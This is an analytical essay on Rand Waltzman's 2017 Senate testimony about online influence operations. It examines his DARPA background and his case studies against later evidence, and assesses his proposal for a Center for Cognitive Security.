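# Rand Waltzman's 2017 Senate testimony "The Weaponization of Information"

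## What was the testimony, and where did it come from?

*The Weaponization of Information* is the written testimony that Rand Waltzman, a computer scientist, gave to a subcommittee of the United States Senate on 27 April 2017. Waltzman worked at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that studies public policy. He testified about organised efforts to shape what an audience believes or does, which he called information operations or influence operations. He told the senators that the internet and social media had made mass manipulation possible for small groups as well as states, and that ordinary cybersecurity gave little protection against it. He wanted the country to build that protection, which he called cognitive security.

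### The hearing

Waltzman appeared before the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Defense Department. The new subcommittee had held two classified briefings on cyber threats, but this was its first open hearing, as Nextgov reported in *Senate cyber panel makes public debut* (2017). The hearing took place less than six months after the November 2016 presidential election, in which Russia had interfered by spreading propaganda online and stealing and leaking campaign emails.

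Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the subcommittee, asked for a hearing that would be "forward-, not backward-looking", according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Cyber Enabled Information Operations* (2019). He did not want to argue about that election again, and noted that experts saw no sign of damage to the voting machinery or the count. He wanted to learn how cyberspace had changed the reach, speed and precision of information operations, and hoped the answers would provide a basis for legislation and oversight. The invitation letter, which one of the witnesses quoted, also asked for technical, organisational and operational ways to detect and counter such operations. This helps to explain why so much of Waltzman's written statement consists of proposals.

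Four witnesses testified. Chris Inglis had been deputy director of the National Security Agency. Michael Lumpkin had served as acting under secretary of defense for policy and had later run the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. Clint Watts, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, had tracked Russian influence on social media and had told the Senate Intelligence Committee about it four weeks earlier. Waltzman was the research scientist among them. The session lasted just over an hour. Six senators attended, but only Rounds, Bill Nelson and Richard Blumenthal asked questions.

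### Waltzman and the SMISC program

Waltzman worked in artificial intelligence before he turned to propaganda. According to the Potomac Institute's short biography, *Dr. Rand Waltzman*, he started in 1983 at Teknowledge, which it describes as the world's first commercial AI company. He earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland in 1989 under Azriel Rosenfeld, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Rand Waltzman*. He then managed research on AI and image understanding at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). After that, he taught computer science at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and worked as a chief scientist at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

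He returned to DARPA for a second tour of five years. A program manager there picks a research problem, writes the call for proposals and oversees the outside teams the agency pays to work on it. Waltzman created two programs, one on spotting insiders who might betray or harm their own organisation and the other on social media. He then moved to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and later to RAND. He joined RAND in January 2017, less than four months before he testified, if the dates in *Rand Waltzman*, his entry on the career-listing site The Org, are right.

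The Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) program is the closest thing the testimony has to a research base, although Waltzman did not name it in either of his statements to the subcommittee. He opened it in July 2011 with a call for proposals, DARPA's *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011), which offered about $42 million for basic research over roughly three years. The call's four goals were to detect and track ideas and deceptive messages as they spread, recognise organised persuasion campaigns, identify the people behind a campaign and measure its effects, and help answer hostile campaigns with counter-messages.

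DARPA divided the work so that the people who wrote the detection software would not also test it. Several teams would write the algorithms, and a separate team would build a closed environment for experiments, such as a private social network of two to five thousand consenting participants or an online role-playing game with tens of thousands of players. A third group would run the tests, using a "red team" to plant influence campaigns in the closed environment and see whether the software could find them. This design let researchers score a detector against a known campaign, which is rarely possible on real social media.

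The fourth goal took SMISC beyond detection. DARPA listed automated content generation and bots among the relevant technologies, tools that a propagandist would also want. The agency specified in its program summary, *SMISC*, that it meant to counter deception "with truthful information". It also required researchers to certify that they had not gathered Americans' personal data in breach of privacy law or Defense Department policy.

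Waltzman's *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program* puts the program's final cost at about $50 million, after "additions of various types" to the original $42 million, and its output at more than 200 published papers, none of them classified. The cost can be checked against the agency's budget requests to Congress. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) lists $10.7 million for SMISC in fiscal year 2012, a planned $14.7 million for 2013 and a request of $20.2 million for 2014. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2015) gives a lower 2014 figure of $14.6 million, with $6.1 million for 2015 and nothing for 2016.

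The latest figures for each year add up to about $46 million, so Waltzman's $50 million looks like a fair round number. The 2013 amount is a plan and may differ from what DARPA spent. The total also covers only DARPA's basic research account, so money from elsewhere could make up the difference.

The number of papers is harder to confirm. DARPA gives no total on its program page or in these budget entries. The figure comes from Waltzman, who attached a bibliography from April 2015 that he described as at least partial. Even a confirmed count would not show how well the tools worked. In its 2015 budget entry, DARPA reported that researchers had "refined" and "improved" their algorithms, but gave no success or error rates.

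### What he had already written in 2015

Most of the diagnosis in Waltzman's Senate testimony was more than a year and a half old. In September 2015 the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, published a brief by him under a nearly identical title. The Information Professionals Association, which he co-founded, hosts a reprint on its site as *Weaponization of the Information Environment*. The brief already contains the claim that online influence is open to anyone, easy to measure and easy to hide. It also contains two of the testimony's main cases, a hijacked news-agency Twitter account and a falsely captioned video in India, and the terms he used to explain them, "cognitive hacking" and "cognitive vulnerability". The testimony reuses whole sentences from the brief with only light changes.

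The passage on what to do came from a second text from the same month, a draft proposal called *A Center for Cognitive Security*. In it, Waltzman defined cognitive security, distinguished it from computer security and called for a center to develop it. He copied three paragraphs of it into the written statement. For a third case, an incident in Iraq in 2006, he drew on an article he had written for *Time* in October 2015. He acknowledged the reuse, putting the passage from the proposal in quotation marks and citing all three texts in his footnotes. Because he had formed his view before the Russian operation of 2016, the testimony is a poor guide to what people learned from that operation. Neither of his statements discusses the 2016 US election.

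The draft proposal also shows how closely the center was tied to SMISC. Waltzman listed a dozen research problems for the center, and several match DARPA's descriptions of SMISC almost word for word. They include real-time detection and tracking of memes (ideas that spread from person to person) "at scale", "social malware detection", and "high fidelity diffusion models", meaning simulations of how messages travel through a network. DARPA had listed some of these as accomplishments for 2014 and others as plans for 2015, the last year it budgeted for the program. It seems reasonable to read the center as partly an attempt to continue that research elsewhere. Nearly six years after the 2011 call, Waltzman wrote that he had more than enough ideas for a "SMISC II in case anybody is interested". A senator weighing the proposal might have wanted to know that he had an interest in the outcome, though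 that does not make the proposal wrong.

In the 2015 brief, Waltzman complained at length that American researchers and officials faced "suffocating constraints" on access to public social media data, while every adversary could use it freely. He feared that adversaries would benefit most from SMISC's published results. The 2017 written statement reduces this to a remark that legal and policy issues paralyse the government.

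In the 2015 brief, Waltzman mentioned Russia only when he quoted Dmitry Kiselev, the head of a state media company, calling objectivity a myth. He wrote about adversaries in general, from states down to "a handful of people with malicious intent". The main additions in the 2017 testimony were a section on the Russian threat and another on a strategy to counter it. He cited the Russian defence minister's announcement, in February 2017, of a military force for information operations. He also cited a Russian military glossary, from which he concluded that Moscow treats information warfare as permanent while Western governments reserve it for open hostilities. He judged Russian techniques to be fairly crude and therefore detectable, and he expected them to improve once someone began to resist.

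The strategy section was also new. In it, Waltzman proposed "information maps", software that tracks how information flows from its sources to its audiences. He drew on a review by two RAND colleagues, Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews, of psychological research on propaganda. These additions fitted the request from Rounds, who had asked about Russian capabilities in particular.

### The spoken and the written statement

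Rounds gave each witness five minutes to speak and entered their full written statements into the record. Waltzman selected different material for his spoken remarks than for his written statement, and each version includes requests missing from the other.

He opened with the incident in Iraq, which is also in the written statement, and then gave an example that is not. In December 2011, he said, opponents of the Russian government planned to organise a Moscow protest on Twitter through the hashtag Triumfalnaya, and government supporters buried their instructions in junk messages. He called this a cognitive denial of service. The junk messages overwhelmed the people trying to read the instructions, while Twitter itself kept running. His spoken statement mentions Russia only in this example, where the targets were Russians.

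In the spoken version, Waltzman made a second recommendation besides the center. He asked for a body such as the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank for long-range questions, to study the laws and policies that hamper American operations in this field. He had made the same legal complaint in 2015, and he raised it again during questions, telling Blumenthal that restrictions on what they may do, more than low pay, drive talented young people out of government work.

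In his five-minute statement, Waltzman did not mention the Twitter hijacking, the Indian video, Russian military doctrine, the information maps or the question of who would pay for the center. He referred the senators to the written text for these. He also trimmed his script as he spoke. In the script, *Opening Statement of Rand Waltzman*, he warned of people using the information infrastructure to "influence and manipulate entire populations", but that phrase is missing from the transcript.

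In a footnote on the first page of the written statement, Waltzman said that the opinions and conclusions were his alone and should not be taken as those of RAND or the sponsors of its research. The testimony is an expert's argument, much of it older than his job at RAND, and quoting it as a RAND finding would be a mistake.

### The terms and the argument

Waltzman took his definition of "information operations" from RAND's website. It covers collecting tactical information about an adversary and spreading propaganda to gain an advantage over an opponent. He added that the definition applies in civilian life as well as in war. He said little about collecting information, and nearly all of the testimony concerns attempts to change what people think and do.

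Waltzman used "information environment" in the written statement without defining it, but he had defined it in both the brief and the draft proposal of 2015, drawing on the Defense Department's dictionary. The term covers all the people, organisations and systems that collect, process, spread or act on information, so it includes a newspaper's readers and a power grid as well as the newspaper's web server. His criticism of cybersecurity depends on this broad definition. He calls a defence that covers only the machines "too narrow" because people are also part of what needs defending.

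Waltzman argued that social media let anyone with modest means reach a large audience at once, measure its response and stay hidden, and that a false message works when it fits fears the audience already has. Securing computers does not prevent this, because an attacker may never need to break into one. He said that Russia conducts such operations continuously and other adversaries can copy it, while the United States lacks the organisation and legal basis to respond. He therefore wanted a nongovernmental center to develop the missing defence. He told the senators that the technology for it largely existed and that the remaining question was whether the country had the will to use it.

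## How did Waltzman say mass manipulation works, and does the evidence bear him out?

In his written statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Waltzman began his diagnosis by claiming that online influence had become open to anyone, easy to measure and easy to hide. He said its effects could be measured with data that show how individuals and crowds respond to a message. Its source could be hidden because people may pick up an idea from an anonymous stranger, or from the design of a website, without knowing who wanted them to have it.

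Waltzman sorted attacks by the weakness they exploit, which can be technical (such as a poorly protected account), psychological (such as a crowd's readiness to believe the worst of its neighbours), or both. He used the term cognitive hacking for changing people's behaviour by feeding them information chosen to exploit how they think, whether or not anyone breaks into a computer. For this to work, he argued, the message has to spread fast and far, and it has to exploit a cognitive vulnerability, an audience's readiness to accept a claim because it fits existing fears or anxieties. In a 2015 brief reprinted by the Information Professionals Association, he wrote that such an audience accepts the claim "without too much critical thinking".

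Waltzman also described a six-step campaign that applies these ideas to a whole population. The campaigners divide the population into communities, work out who is receptive to what, and study how ideas travel and which stories dominate. They then promote a story of their own to displace an unwelcome one, watch the response and adjust. Waltzman wrote that the technology for every step already existed, but he named nobody who had carried out all six. His four main cases are single messages or short bursts. At most they can show that false or junk messages cause trouble quickly, not that someone can steer a population's beliefs for long.

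### The hijacked account and the false caption

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Waltzman wrote that US shares lost and regained roughly $136 billion in value within about five minutes. Market reports from that day support this, showing that the Dow Jones index fell by more than 140 points and recovered within minutes. Investors had fresh reason to be afraid, because bombs had killed three people at the Boston Marathon eight days earlier.

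The case fits the idea of cognitive vulnerability less well than Waltzman suggested. Some of the sellers were probably trading programs that react automatically to headlines, rather than people whose anxieties could be exploited. The fall was also very short because the news agency and the White House quickly denied the report.

His second case is the rioting between Hindus and Muslims around Muzaffarnagar, in northern India, in September 2013. In his telling, a Hindu girl complained that a Muslim boy had verbally abused her, and her brother and cousin reportedly killed him. Somebody then posted a video of two men being beaten to death, with a caption identifying the victims as Hindus and the mob as Muslim. It took 13,000 troops to end the violence that followed. The video showed a 2010 lynching in Pakistan, so Waltzman was right that the caption was false.

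However, Waltzman mentioned the murder of the girl's brother and cousin only as a rumour that spread by telephone and social media, which leaves the impression that it never happened. A mob did kill the two young men, and in 2019 an Indian court convicted seven people of the murder. Because the false video was attached to a real crime, the audience had good reason to find its caption plausible, which makes the case a better illustration of cognitive vulnerability. But the case is also a weaker illustration of what a video can do by itself. The killings and the angry public meetings after them would have inflamed the district anyway, and it is hard to say how much the video added.

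### The raid in Baghdad

Waltzman's Iraqi example was Operation Valhalla. He wrote that a battalion of US Special Forces fought a death squad of the Jaish al-Mahdi, a Shiite militia, in March 2006, killing 16 or 17 of its men and rescuing a hostage. Within an hour, other militiamen had arranged the bodies to look like men murdered at prayer and sent out photographs and press releases in Arabic and English. The US military took almost three days to tell its side, and an investigation kept the battalion out of action for 30 days. Waltzman considered this a defeat inflicted "without using physical force".

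News reports from the time do not use the name Valhalla, but a raid in north-east Baghdad on 26 March 2006 matches his account in date, death toll and the rescue of a hostage. Part of his story has good support. *How disinformation shut down US special operators* quotes the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which confirmed the 30-day suspension and blamed it on disinformation. The article also says that footage from the soldiers' helmet cameras contradicted the militia's version of the raid.

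Other details do not hold up so well. Two American generals told reporters that 25 US troops had played a backup role to 50 Iraqi special operations soldiers, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Iraqi Shiites rage over Sunday raid*. They may have wanted to stress the Iraqi role, but a force of that size is far smaller than a US battalion. They spoke early on the Tuesday, less than two days after the raid. The military had also issued a statement, which was included in *At Least 16 Iraqis Killed in US-Backed Raid in Baghdad* by Voice of America (VOA), the US government's broadcaster. A fuller rebuttal came on the Wednesday, when an Iraqi commander told Western reporters that his men had fought their way in and found no prayer mats, as reported in VOA's *Iraqi Commander Contradicts Shi'ite Account of Deadly Raid* (2006). Waltzman's "almost three days" may refer to that kind of detailed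 answer, but the military had already responded publicly by then.

It also seems unlikely that all the dead were militiamen. One was Kamal Manahi Anbar, a 28-year-old trainee reporter who was carrying a notebook. Newswatch's *Iraqi cub reporter was among victims of contentious raid* (2006) describes him as the first unarmed civilian identified among the victims. Iraq Body Count's entry *6-22 killed in raid on mosque in Ur, Baghdad* lists a cleric in his eighties, three people in their sixties and a teenager. The range in its title reflects how far the accounts differed. So even if the militia staged the prayer scene, the public anger was partly about real civilian deaths.

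Social media probably mattered less than Waltzman implied. In March 2006 Twitter had not yet opened to the public and Facebook was mainly for students. State television showed Iraqis more than a dozen bodies in what looked like a prayer room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Police Say U.S.-Led Raid Kills at Least 17 at Shiite Mosque*. Iraqi police and politicians repeated the accusation. Democracy Now!'s *Iraqi Accuses U.S. of Massacre At Shiite Mosque* (2006) reported that Shiite leaders suspended talks on a new government and the governor of Baghdad province stopped cooperating with US forces. Waltzman also called the incident an early demonstration that adversaries could monitor American reactions in real time and adjust their messages, but he offered no evidence that the militia had done so.

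### The flooded hashtag

Researchers have studied the Moscow case of December 2011, Waltzman's example of a cognitive denial of service, more closely than his other cases. He told the senators that government supporters had posted ten junk tweets a second under the protesters' hashtag, Triumfalnaya, and that Twitter did not intervene because the tweets broke none of its rules. He said the flood "brought the thing to its knees and destroyed the operation".

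*Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, by Thomas, Grier and Paxson, confirms from Twitter's own records that the flood was real. An unknown attacker used 25,860 fraudulent accounts to send 440,793 tweets on 5 and 6 December, aimed at 20 hashtags about the disputed parliamentary election. The attack peaked at 1,846 tweets a minute, about three times Waltzman's figure, although the average over the two days was much lower.

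Thomas and colleagues also found good evidence for his claim that influence is now cheap and easy to hide. The attackers had probably bought the accounts from a commercial spam supplier. Only 1 per cent of logins to these accounts came from Russia, compared with 56 per cent for genuine users in the same discussions. Some of the accounts had mocked a Russian anti-corruption blogger months earlier, which fits Waltzman's view that the attackers supported the government, but nobody has identified the attackers. The method was not unique to Russia. Verkamp and Gupta's *Five Incidents, One Theme* examined five political events from 2011 and 2012 in which spam was used to drown out speech on Twitter.

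His claim about Twitter's inaction is at best incomplete. The company's spam rules covered duplicate posts and irrelevant posts on popular topics, and by the time of the study Twitter had suspended 24,203 of the accounts, about 94 per cent. Thomas and colleagues do not say how many it suspended during the attack.

The flood also fell well short of silencing the conversation. Genuine users posted 876,774 tweets under the attacked hashtags over the same two days, about twice as many as the bots. Most searches used Twitter's default setting, which favoured popular posts and those from a user's own contacts, and returned 53 per cent fewer junk tweets than searches that listed the newest first.

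The protest also went ahead. Hundreds of people, and by some reports more than a thousand, gathered on Triumfalnaya Square on the evening of 6 December, and police arrested over 250. Attendance had been five to six thousand at a rally in central Moscow on 5 December, and it reached nearly 100,000 on both 10 and 24 December, according to *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020). Protests took place in more than 100 cities. Nobody can now measure whether the flood kept some people away from the square on the first nights, but it did not destroy the operation.

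One reason is that the organisers did not depend on Twitter. In an online survey of protesters that Enikolopov and colleagues cite, 67 per cent had learned of the coming protests from VK, Russia's most popular social network. The economists also tested whether VK itself led people to protest. Its first users were mostly students at the founder's university in St Petersburg, so cities that happened to send more students there in those years had more VK users for reasons unrelated to politics. Comparing 625 cities, excluding Moscow and St Petersburg, they estimated that a 10 per cent increase in VK users raised the number of protesters by 19 per cent. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023), a later summary of the work, reports that the result held after the team corrected mistakes in two control variables.

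This gives Waltzman's general idea some support. The economists concluded that VK helped mainly by making protest easier to organise, since people in cities with more VK users were, if anything, more favourable to the government. An attacker who succeeded in blocking coordination could therefore do harm. But in Moscow the attacker blocked only part of one channel, while others stayed open.

### Russia

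Waltzman thought Russia had adapted Soviet methods of subversion to the internet. He contrasted Russia's permanent information warfare with the West's occasional use of it, citing a 1996 Pentagon advisory report for the Western side. But Clint Watts, another witness at the hearing, said the United States had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on influence and information operations since 2001, so the contrast may describe official doctrine better than practice.

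He also cited an observation by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, that war is now conducted with roughly four nonmilitary measures for every military one. We can learn little about information operations from this ratio, because by Waltzman's own account the nonmilitary measures include economic sanctions, diplomatic ruptures and political pressure. The ratio may also be poor evidence of Russian strategy. Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia who had popularised the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine", publicly apologised for it in *Foreign Policy* in 2018. He argued that Gerasimov had been describing how Moscow believed the West brought down governments, in the Arab Spring for example, and that Western readers had mistaken this for a Russian plan.

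Waltzman's account of methods is better supported. He wrote that Russian operators send audiences several conflicting stories at once to make them distrust the European Union and their own governments. He relied for the psychology on his colleagues Paul and Matthews, who in 2016 had called the Russian approach a "firehose of falsehood". They reviewed experiments showing that people are poor judges of what is true, take shortcuts when they have too much information, and find familiar claims appealing even when they are false. Even false evidence makes a claim more persuasive. Paul and Matthews concluded that Russian propaganda had "the potential to be highly effective". That is a reasonable inference from general research on persuasion, but it does not measure what any Russian campaign achieved.

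Waltzman noted that testing and revising a message costs very little compared with a weapon, and he predicted an arms race once the targets began to resist. He wrote that existing technology could detect the bots and paid commenters in the meantime. The record on detection is mixed. Watts told the senators that social media monitoring tools had missed Russia's interference in the 2016 election. In the Moscow case, Twitter caught nearly all the accounts that took part, but it had suspended only a fifth of the roughly 975,000 similar accounts that Thomas and colleagues traced to the same kind of supplier.

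### Do such operations change minds?

The best test of a Russian campaign's effect on individual Americans is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The Internet Research Agency was an organisation close to the Russian government that posed as ordinary Americans online. The researchers surveyed 1,496 Americans three times between April and October 2016, and these people also shared their Twitter account names and reported after the election how they had voted. The researchers then collected the 1.2 billion posts from everyone these people followed and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as foreign influence operations. This let them test whether the change in a person's views over the campaign was related to the number of Russian posts that could have appeared in that person's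 feed.

Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the campaign's posts on Twitter, but 1 per cent of the respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. In the last month before the election, respondents had on average about four Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

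The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. They estimated the effect of exposure on the vote for Donald Trump at −0.18 percentage points (90 per cent interval −1.15 to 0.78). For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could also rule out anything larger than a small effect.

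This counts against the idea that a few operators can easily change what a population believes. It also exposes a difficulty in Waltzman's theory. People easily accept a message that fits what they already fear, but such a message has little room to change their views. The Americans who saw the most Russian posts were already likely to favour Trump.

Eady and colleagues do not claim to have measured cause and effect, because nobody assigned the posts at random, and they could not tell which posts people read. They studied only one platform, and their results do not cover the stolen and leaked emails. A similar campaign aimed at undecided voters might have been more effective. They also suggest that the operation's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked, which would have damaged trust in elections without changing anyone's vote.

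Waltzman's own cases mostly concern quick reactions. The fake news of an explosion may have led people to sell shares within minutes, and the mislabelled video may have led people to join a riot within days, perhaps without changing any lasting belief. The null result from 2016 has little bearing on that kind of attack, which seems to me the more convincing part of his warning.

### The "next stage"

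Waltzman wrote that people still had to apply the psychological research by hand, and that full automation "would be the next stage in technology development". Language models have since automated much of this work. In three experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered much less, which fits poorly with Waltzman's account of messages matched to each community's weak points. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. However, participants had agreed to hold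 these conversations, and a propagandist would first have to get people's attention.

In April 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a real-world operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should comment on, like or share other users' posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

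## What is cognitive security, and what did he ask the government to do?

In his spoken remarks to the senators, Waltzman used "cognitive security" as a collective name for the methods and technologies that could counter mass manipulation. His written statement described it as a new research field that differed from computer security in three ways. It deals with large groups and the biases they share, whereas computer security deals with attempts to deceive a few individuals. Hackers deceive people to get into a machine, but an influence operator's whole aim is to change what people think or do. Cognitive security would also rely on formal models and measurement, while computer specialists had discussed such deception, which they call social engineering, in qualitative terms.

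Suppose someone wants to harm a town through its water company. He could email a clerk, pose as her manager and ask for her password. Her mistake helps him only because it gives him access to the company's computers, and the company can respond by changing the password and warning her colleagues. Or he could use a few dozen fake accounts to tell the town's Facebook groups that the water is poisoned. He would succeed once people panicked or stopped trusting the company, without breaking into any computers. A firewall wouldn't help against this, and the company would need to know how many residents have seen the rumour, which groups are passing it on, and whether a correction is reaching the same people.

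The contrasts are differences in emphasis more than firm boundaries. Criminals send phishing emails to millions of people, and many employers measure how many of their staff click on a test message. The hijacking of the Associated Press account combined a break-in with a false story. Waltzman's definition covers attack as well as defence, since he expected an arms race "to influence--and protect from influence" large groups online.

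### Did Waltzman coin the term?

The Information Professionals Association's podcast page *#1 Rand Waltzman on Cognitive Security* credits Waltzman with coining the term "cognitive security." But he co-founded the association, and the published record suggests the term had a shared origin.

In March 2014, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium whose organisers wanted "to establish the field of Cognitive Security (CogSec)" (AAAI, 2014). Tim Hwang, the main contact, co-chaired it with Waltzman, who was then at DARPA. Hwang ran a company that built and studied social bots, automated accounts that pass for people. In their call for papers, the organisers already claimed that anyone could now exert influence, and that it had become measurable and easy to hide.

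The three contrasts appeared later that year in the published account of the event, in almost the same words Waltzman used before the Senate. The co-chairs wrote most of the summaries, according to *Reports of the 2014 AAAI spring symposium series* by Sridharan, Hawes and Hwang. Hwang is a listed author and Waltzman is not, so Hwang may have drafted the definition. In his testimony, Waltzman cited only his own 2015 proposal for the definition.

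Hwang had been working towards the idea for some time. His 2012 talk at a hackers' conference, *I'm Not a Real Friend, But I Play One on the Internet*, proposed treating human networks like computer networks, which people can compromise or defend. He then called this "social hacking". *Socialbots*, an article he wrote with Pearce and Nanis the same year, describes a 2011 contest in which three teams released bots among 500 Twitter users. The winning bot posted cat photographs and stock replies such as "right on baby!". In two weeks it gained 107 followers from the target group and 198 mentions. Hwang and his co-authors thought similar bots could spread false stories or counter them.

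The term "cognitive hacking" is older still. The Dartmouth's *Cybenko* (2002) reported on a study of it by George Cybenko, a Dartmouth College engineering professor who was worried about false information on financial markets and news events. The study came from the college's Semantic Hacking Project (2001–2003). *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) traces the project back to Martin Libicki, who in 1994 distinguished attacks on hardware and software from "semantic" attacks on the meaning of information.

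One of the project's cases was a 1999 share fraud. Three people bought stock in a defunct company for 5 to 17 cents a share, posted more than 500 messages about an imaginary takeover, and made $364,000 when the price reached $15. The Dartmouth team proposed seven countermeasures, including reliability scores for sources and software that compares writing styles to detect one author posing as many people. Thompson has some interest in stressing the project's importance because he worked on it, but the project plainly anticipated much of Waltzman's diagnosis.

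Others used "cognitive security" for something unrelated. A Prague company called Cognitive Security used artificial intelligence to detect attacks on computer networks, according to Cisco, which bought it. Silicon Republic's *Cisco to acquire security firm Cognitive Security* (2013) reported the planned purchase more than a year before the symposium. IBM later used the term to promote its Watson software to security analysts. Thompson and Guillory credit Waltzman's testimony with having "popularized" the term in national security circles. That is easier to defend than the claim that he coined it.

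### Who sets the standard?

Many later definitions focus on the individual mind. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) collects several. A laboratory at West Point, the US Army's academy, defines cognitive security as maintaining rational decision-making under adversarial conditions. Another group defines it as having "trusted boundaries" that protect "cognitive assets" from unauthorised influence or access, which could apply to machines as well as people. Neither definition requires a large group. *Rethinking Cognitive Security*, by the Stanford-based Cognitive Security Task Force, extends the idea to chatbots and content tailored to a single user.

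Researchers still largely lack the measurements Waltzman promised. Allred and colleagues complain that the broad definitions of cognitive security have little connection to anything observable, so nobody can use them to assess how secure a group or system is.

The definitions also contain words that are open to interpretation, such as "rational" and "unauthorised". *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era* refers to "undesired malign influence", which raises the question of who finds it undesired. The owner of a computer can decide who may log in, but nobody has that authority over what a citizen may hear. Persuasion is also a normal part of politics, advertising and religion. Anyone who tries to secure people's thinking must therefore decide which influences are wrongful, and making that decision is a form of power over opinion.

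Waltzman had seen part of this problem. In his 2015 proposal, he wrote that the techniques could serve "ethical or unethical ends", and his example of a good use was encouraging "positive norms" online. He left that paragraph out when he copied the text around it into his testimony.

The best reply is that a defender can object to conduct, such as one person secretly running a thousand accounts or a foreign agency posing as ordinary Americans, without ruling on whether their opinions are correct. Hwang went further in Motherboard's *Weapons of Mass Persuasion* and proposed giving users tools to judge for themselves. One would work like a radar, showing people which sources were gaining influence among their friends. Another would test how easily someone could manipulate a platform's search results or news feed. He did not want to leave the job to the platforms, partly because governments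 can influence them.

I find this reply convincing for the Moscow bots, but it does not cover every case. The Indian video did harm because its caption was false, and somebody had to check the footage and say so. A rule against concealment would also hurt dissidents, who often have good reasons to hide their names.

### The strategy against Russia

Waltzman argued that a defence against Russian operations has to suit local institutions and populations, so each country should develop and manage its own. He wanted each defence to be "whole-of-nation", with government bodies, the armed forces, intelligence agencies, companies, the media, universities and citizens' groups coordinating their work. He said a "discreet" US special operations force could support individual countries and coordinate between them.

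These defenders would work from information maps. To build one, analysts would list the Russian sources active in a country, such as the television station RT, the news service Sputnik, foundations, paid commenters, and Russian-backed companies and political parties. They would then list the audiences, from government and the military to journalists and citizens' groups, and use software to trace how information flows between sources and audiences. The software would update the map continually, answer questions and help plan a coordinated response. Waltzman wrote that adaptable versions of such maps already existed, but he gave no example.

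His list of sources also includes think tanks in the target country and "cross-border social and religious groups". Moscow controls some of these organisations, but others may simply agree with it. Waltzman gave no test for telling the two apart, so a government could use the map to treat its domestic critics as part of a foreign operation.

Chris Inglis, another witness in the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, cited an article on why Finland was not worried about Russian interference in its elections. Finns recognise Russian methods, and their government has already explained its own strategy to them. Finland's example supports the idea of local defences, though its approach depends more on public knowledge than on software.

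Clint Watts was sceptical of "whole-of-government" efforts, which he said give side tasks to agencies with other priorities and leave nobody in charge. He wanted a task force led by one agency. Waltzman's coalition would be even larger than a whole-of-government effort, and he did not say who would lead it in any country. Watts agreed that the first task was to map the Russian effort, but he called many commercial tools for analysing social media "snake oil" and preferred small programs built around what analysts already knew about an adversary.

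The special operations force is another weak point in Waltzman's plan. The disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz (2021) later criticised American efforts as "largely securitized", meaning they relied mainly on the defence, homeland security and diplomatic departments. Waltzman's plan included civilians, but the only American body he gave a role was military. He wanted the strategy to build trust between the defenders and the public, but if people discovered American soldiers working discreetly with local journalists and academics, it would probably reduce that trust.

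### The center

The Center for Cognitive Security would belong to a nonprofit, nongovernmental organisation with international credibility and close ties to government, industry, universities and public interest groups. Waltzman gave it six continuing functions:

1. Bring together experts from many fields to develop policies, strategies and ways to carry them out.
2. Set practical technology goals, evaluate commercial products and turn research results into usable tools.
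3. Work with users on techniques and procedures for applying those tools.
4. Write a research agenda for policy, strategy and technology.
5. Produce education and training materials and run workshops and conferences.
6. Maintain a response team to identify influence campaigns and distribute alerts and warnings.

A core staff would work at the center, while many of the other experts would stay at their home institutions and receive grants or contracts. Waltzman wanted psychologists, computer scientists and engineers, as well as people from marketing and political campaigning, who know how to persuade. He gave no budget or staff numbers.

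Waltzman proposed that the US government pay all the center's costs for the first five years, until it could attract money from industry and other private sources. He admitted that this could look like "undue influence" and damage the center's credibility. His alternative was a mixture of private foundations and "international non-partisan non-governmental organizations", but his only example of the latter was the United Nations. The UN is made up of governments, including Russia's, which would have been unlikely to welcome such a project. The foundations were more realistic, but he named none and did not say which plan he preferred.

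Waltzman told the senators in his spoken statement that the center "would not be operational". By most people's standards, though, a team that identifies live campaigns and sends out warnings is doing operational work. He may have meant only that the center would not run influence campaigns of its own. The distinction between operational and other work is even less clear in his 2015 research agenda, which includes methods for countering adversaries with "semi-automated narrative creation", software that helps to write competing stories. The center would develop and distribute such tools, and others would use them.

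The response team has a model in computer security. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where Waltzman had worked, has hosted a federally funded team of this kind since 1988. Such teams depend on victims coming forward, but Waltzman told Rounds that companies were reluctant to admit attacks because they feared their shareholders' reaction. Computer security engineers can also test whether a flaw in a program lets an intruder in, and will usually agree on the answer, but they have no comparable test for whether a political message is manipulation.

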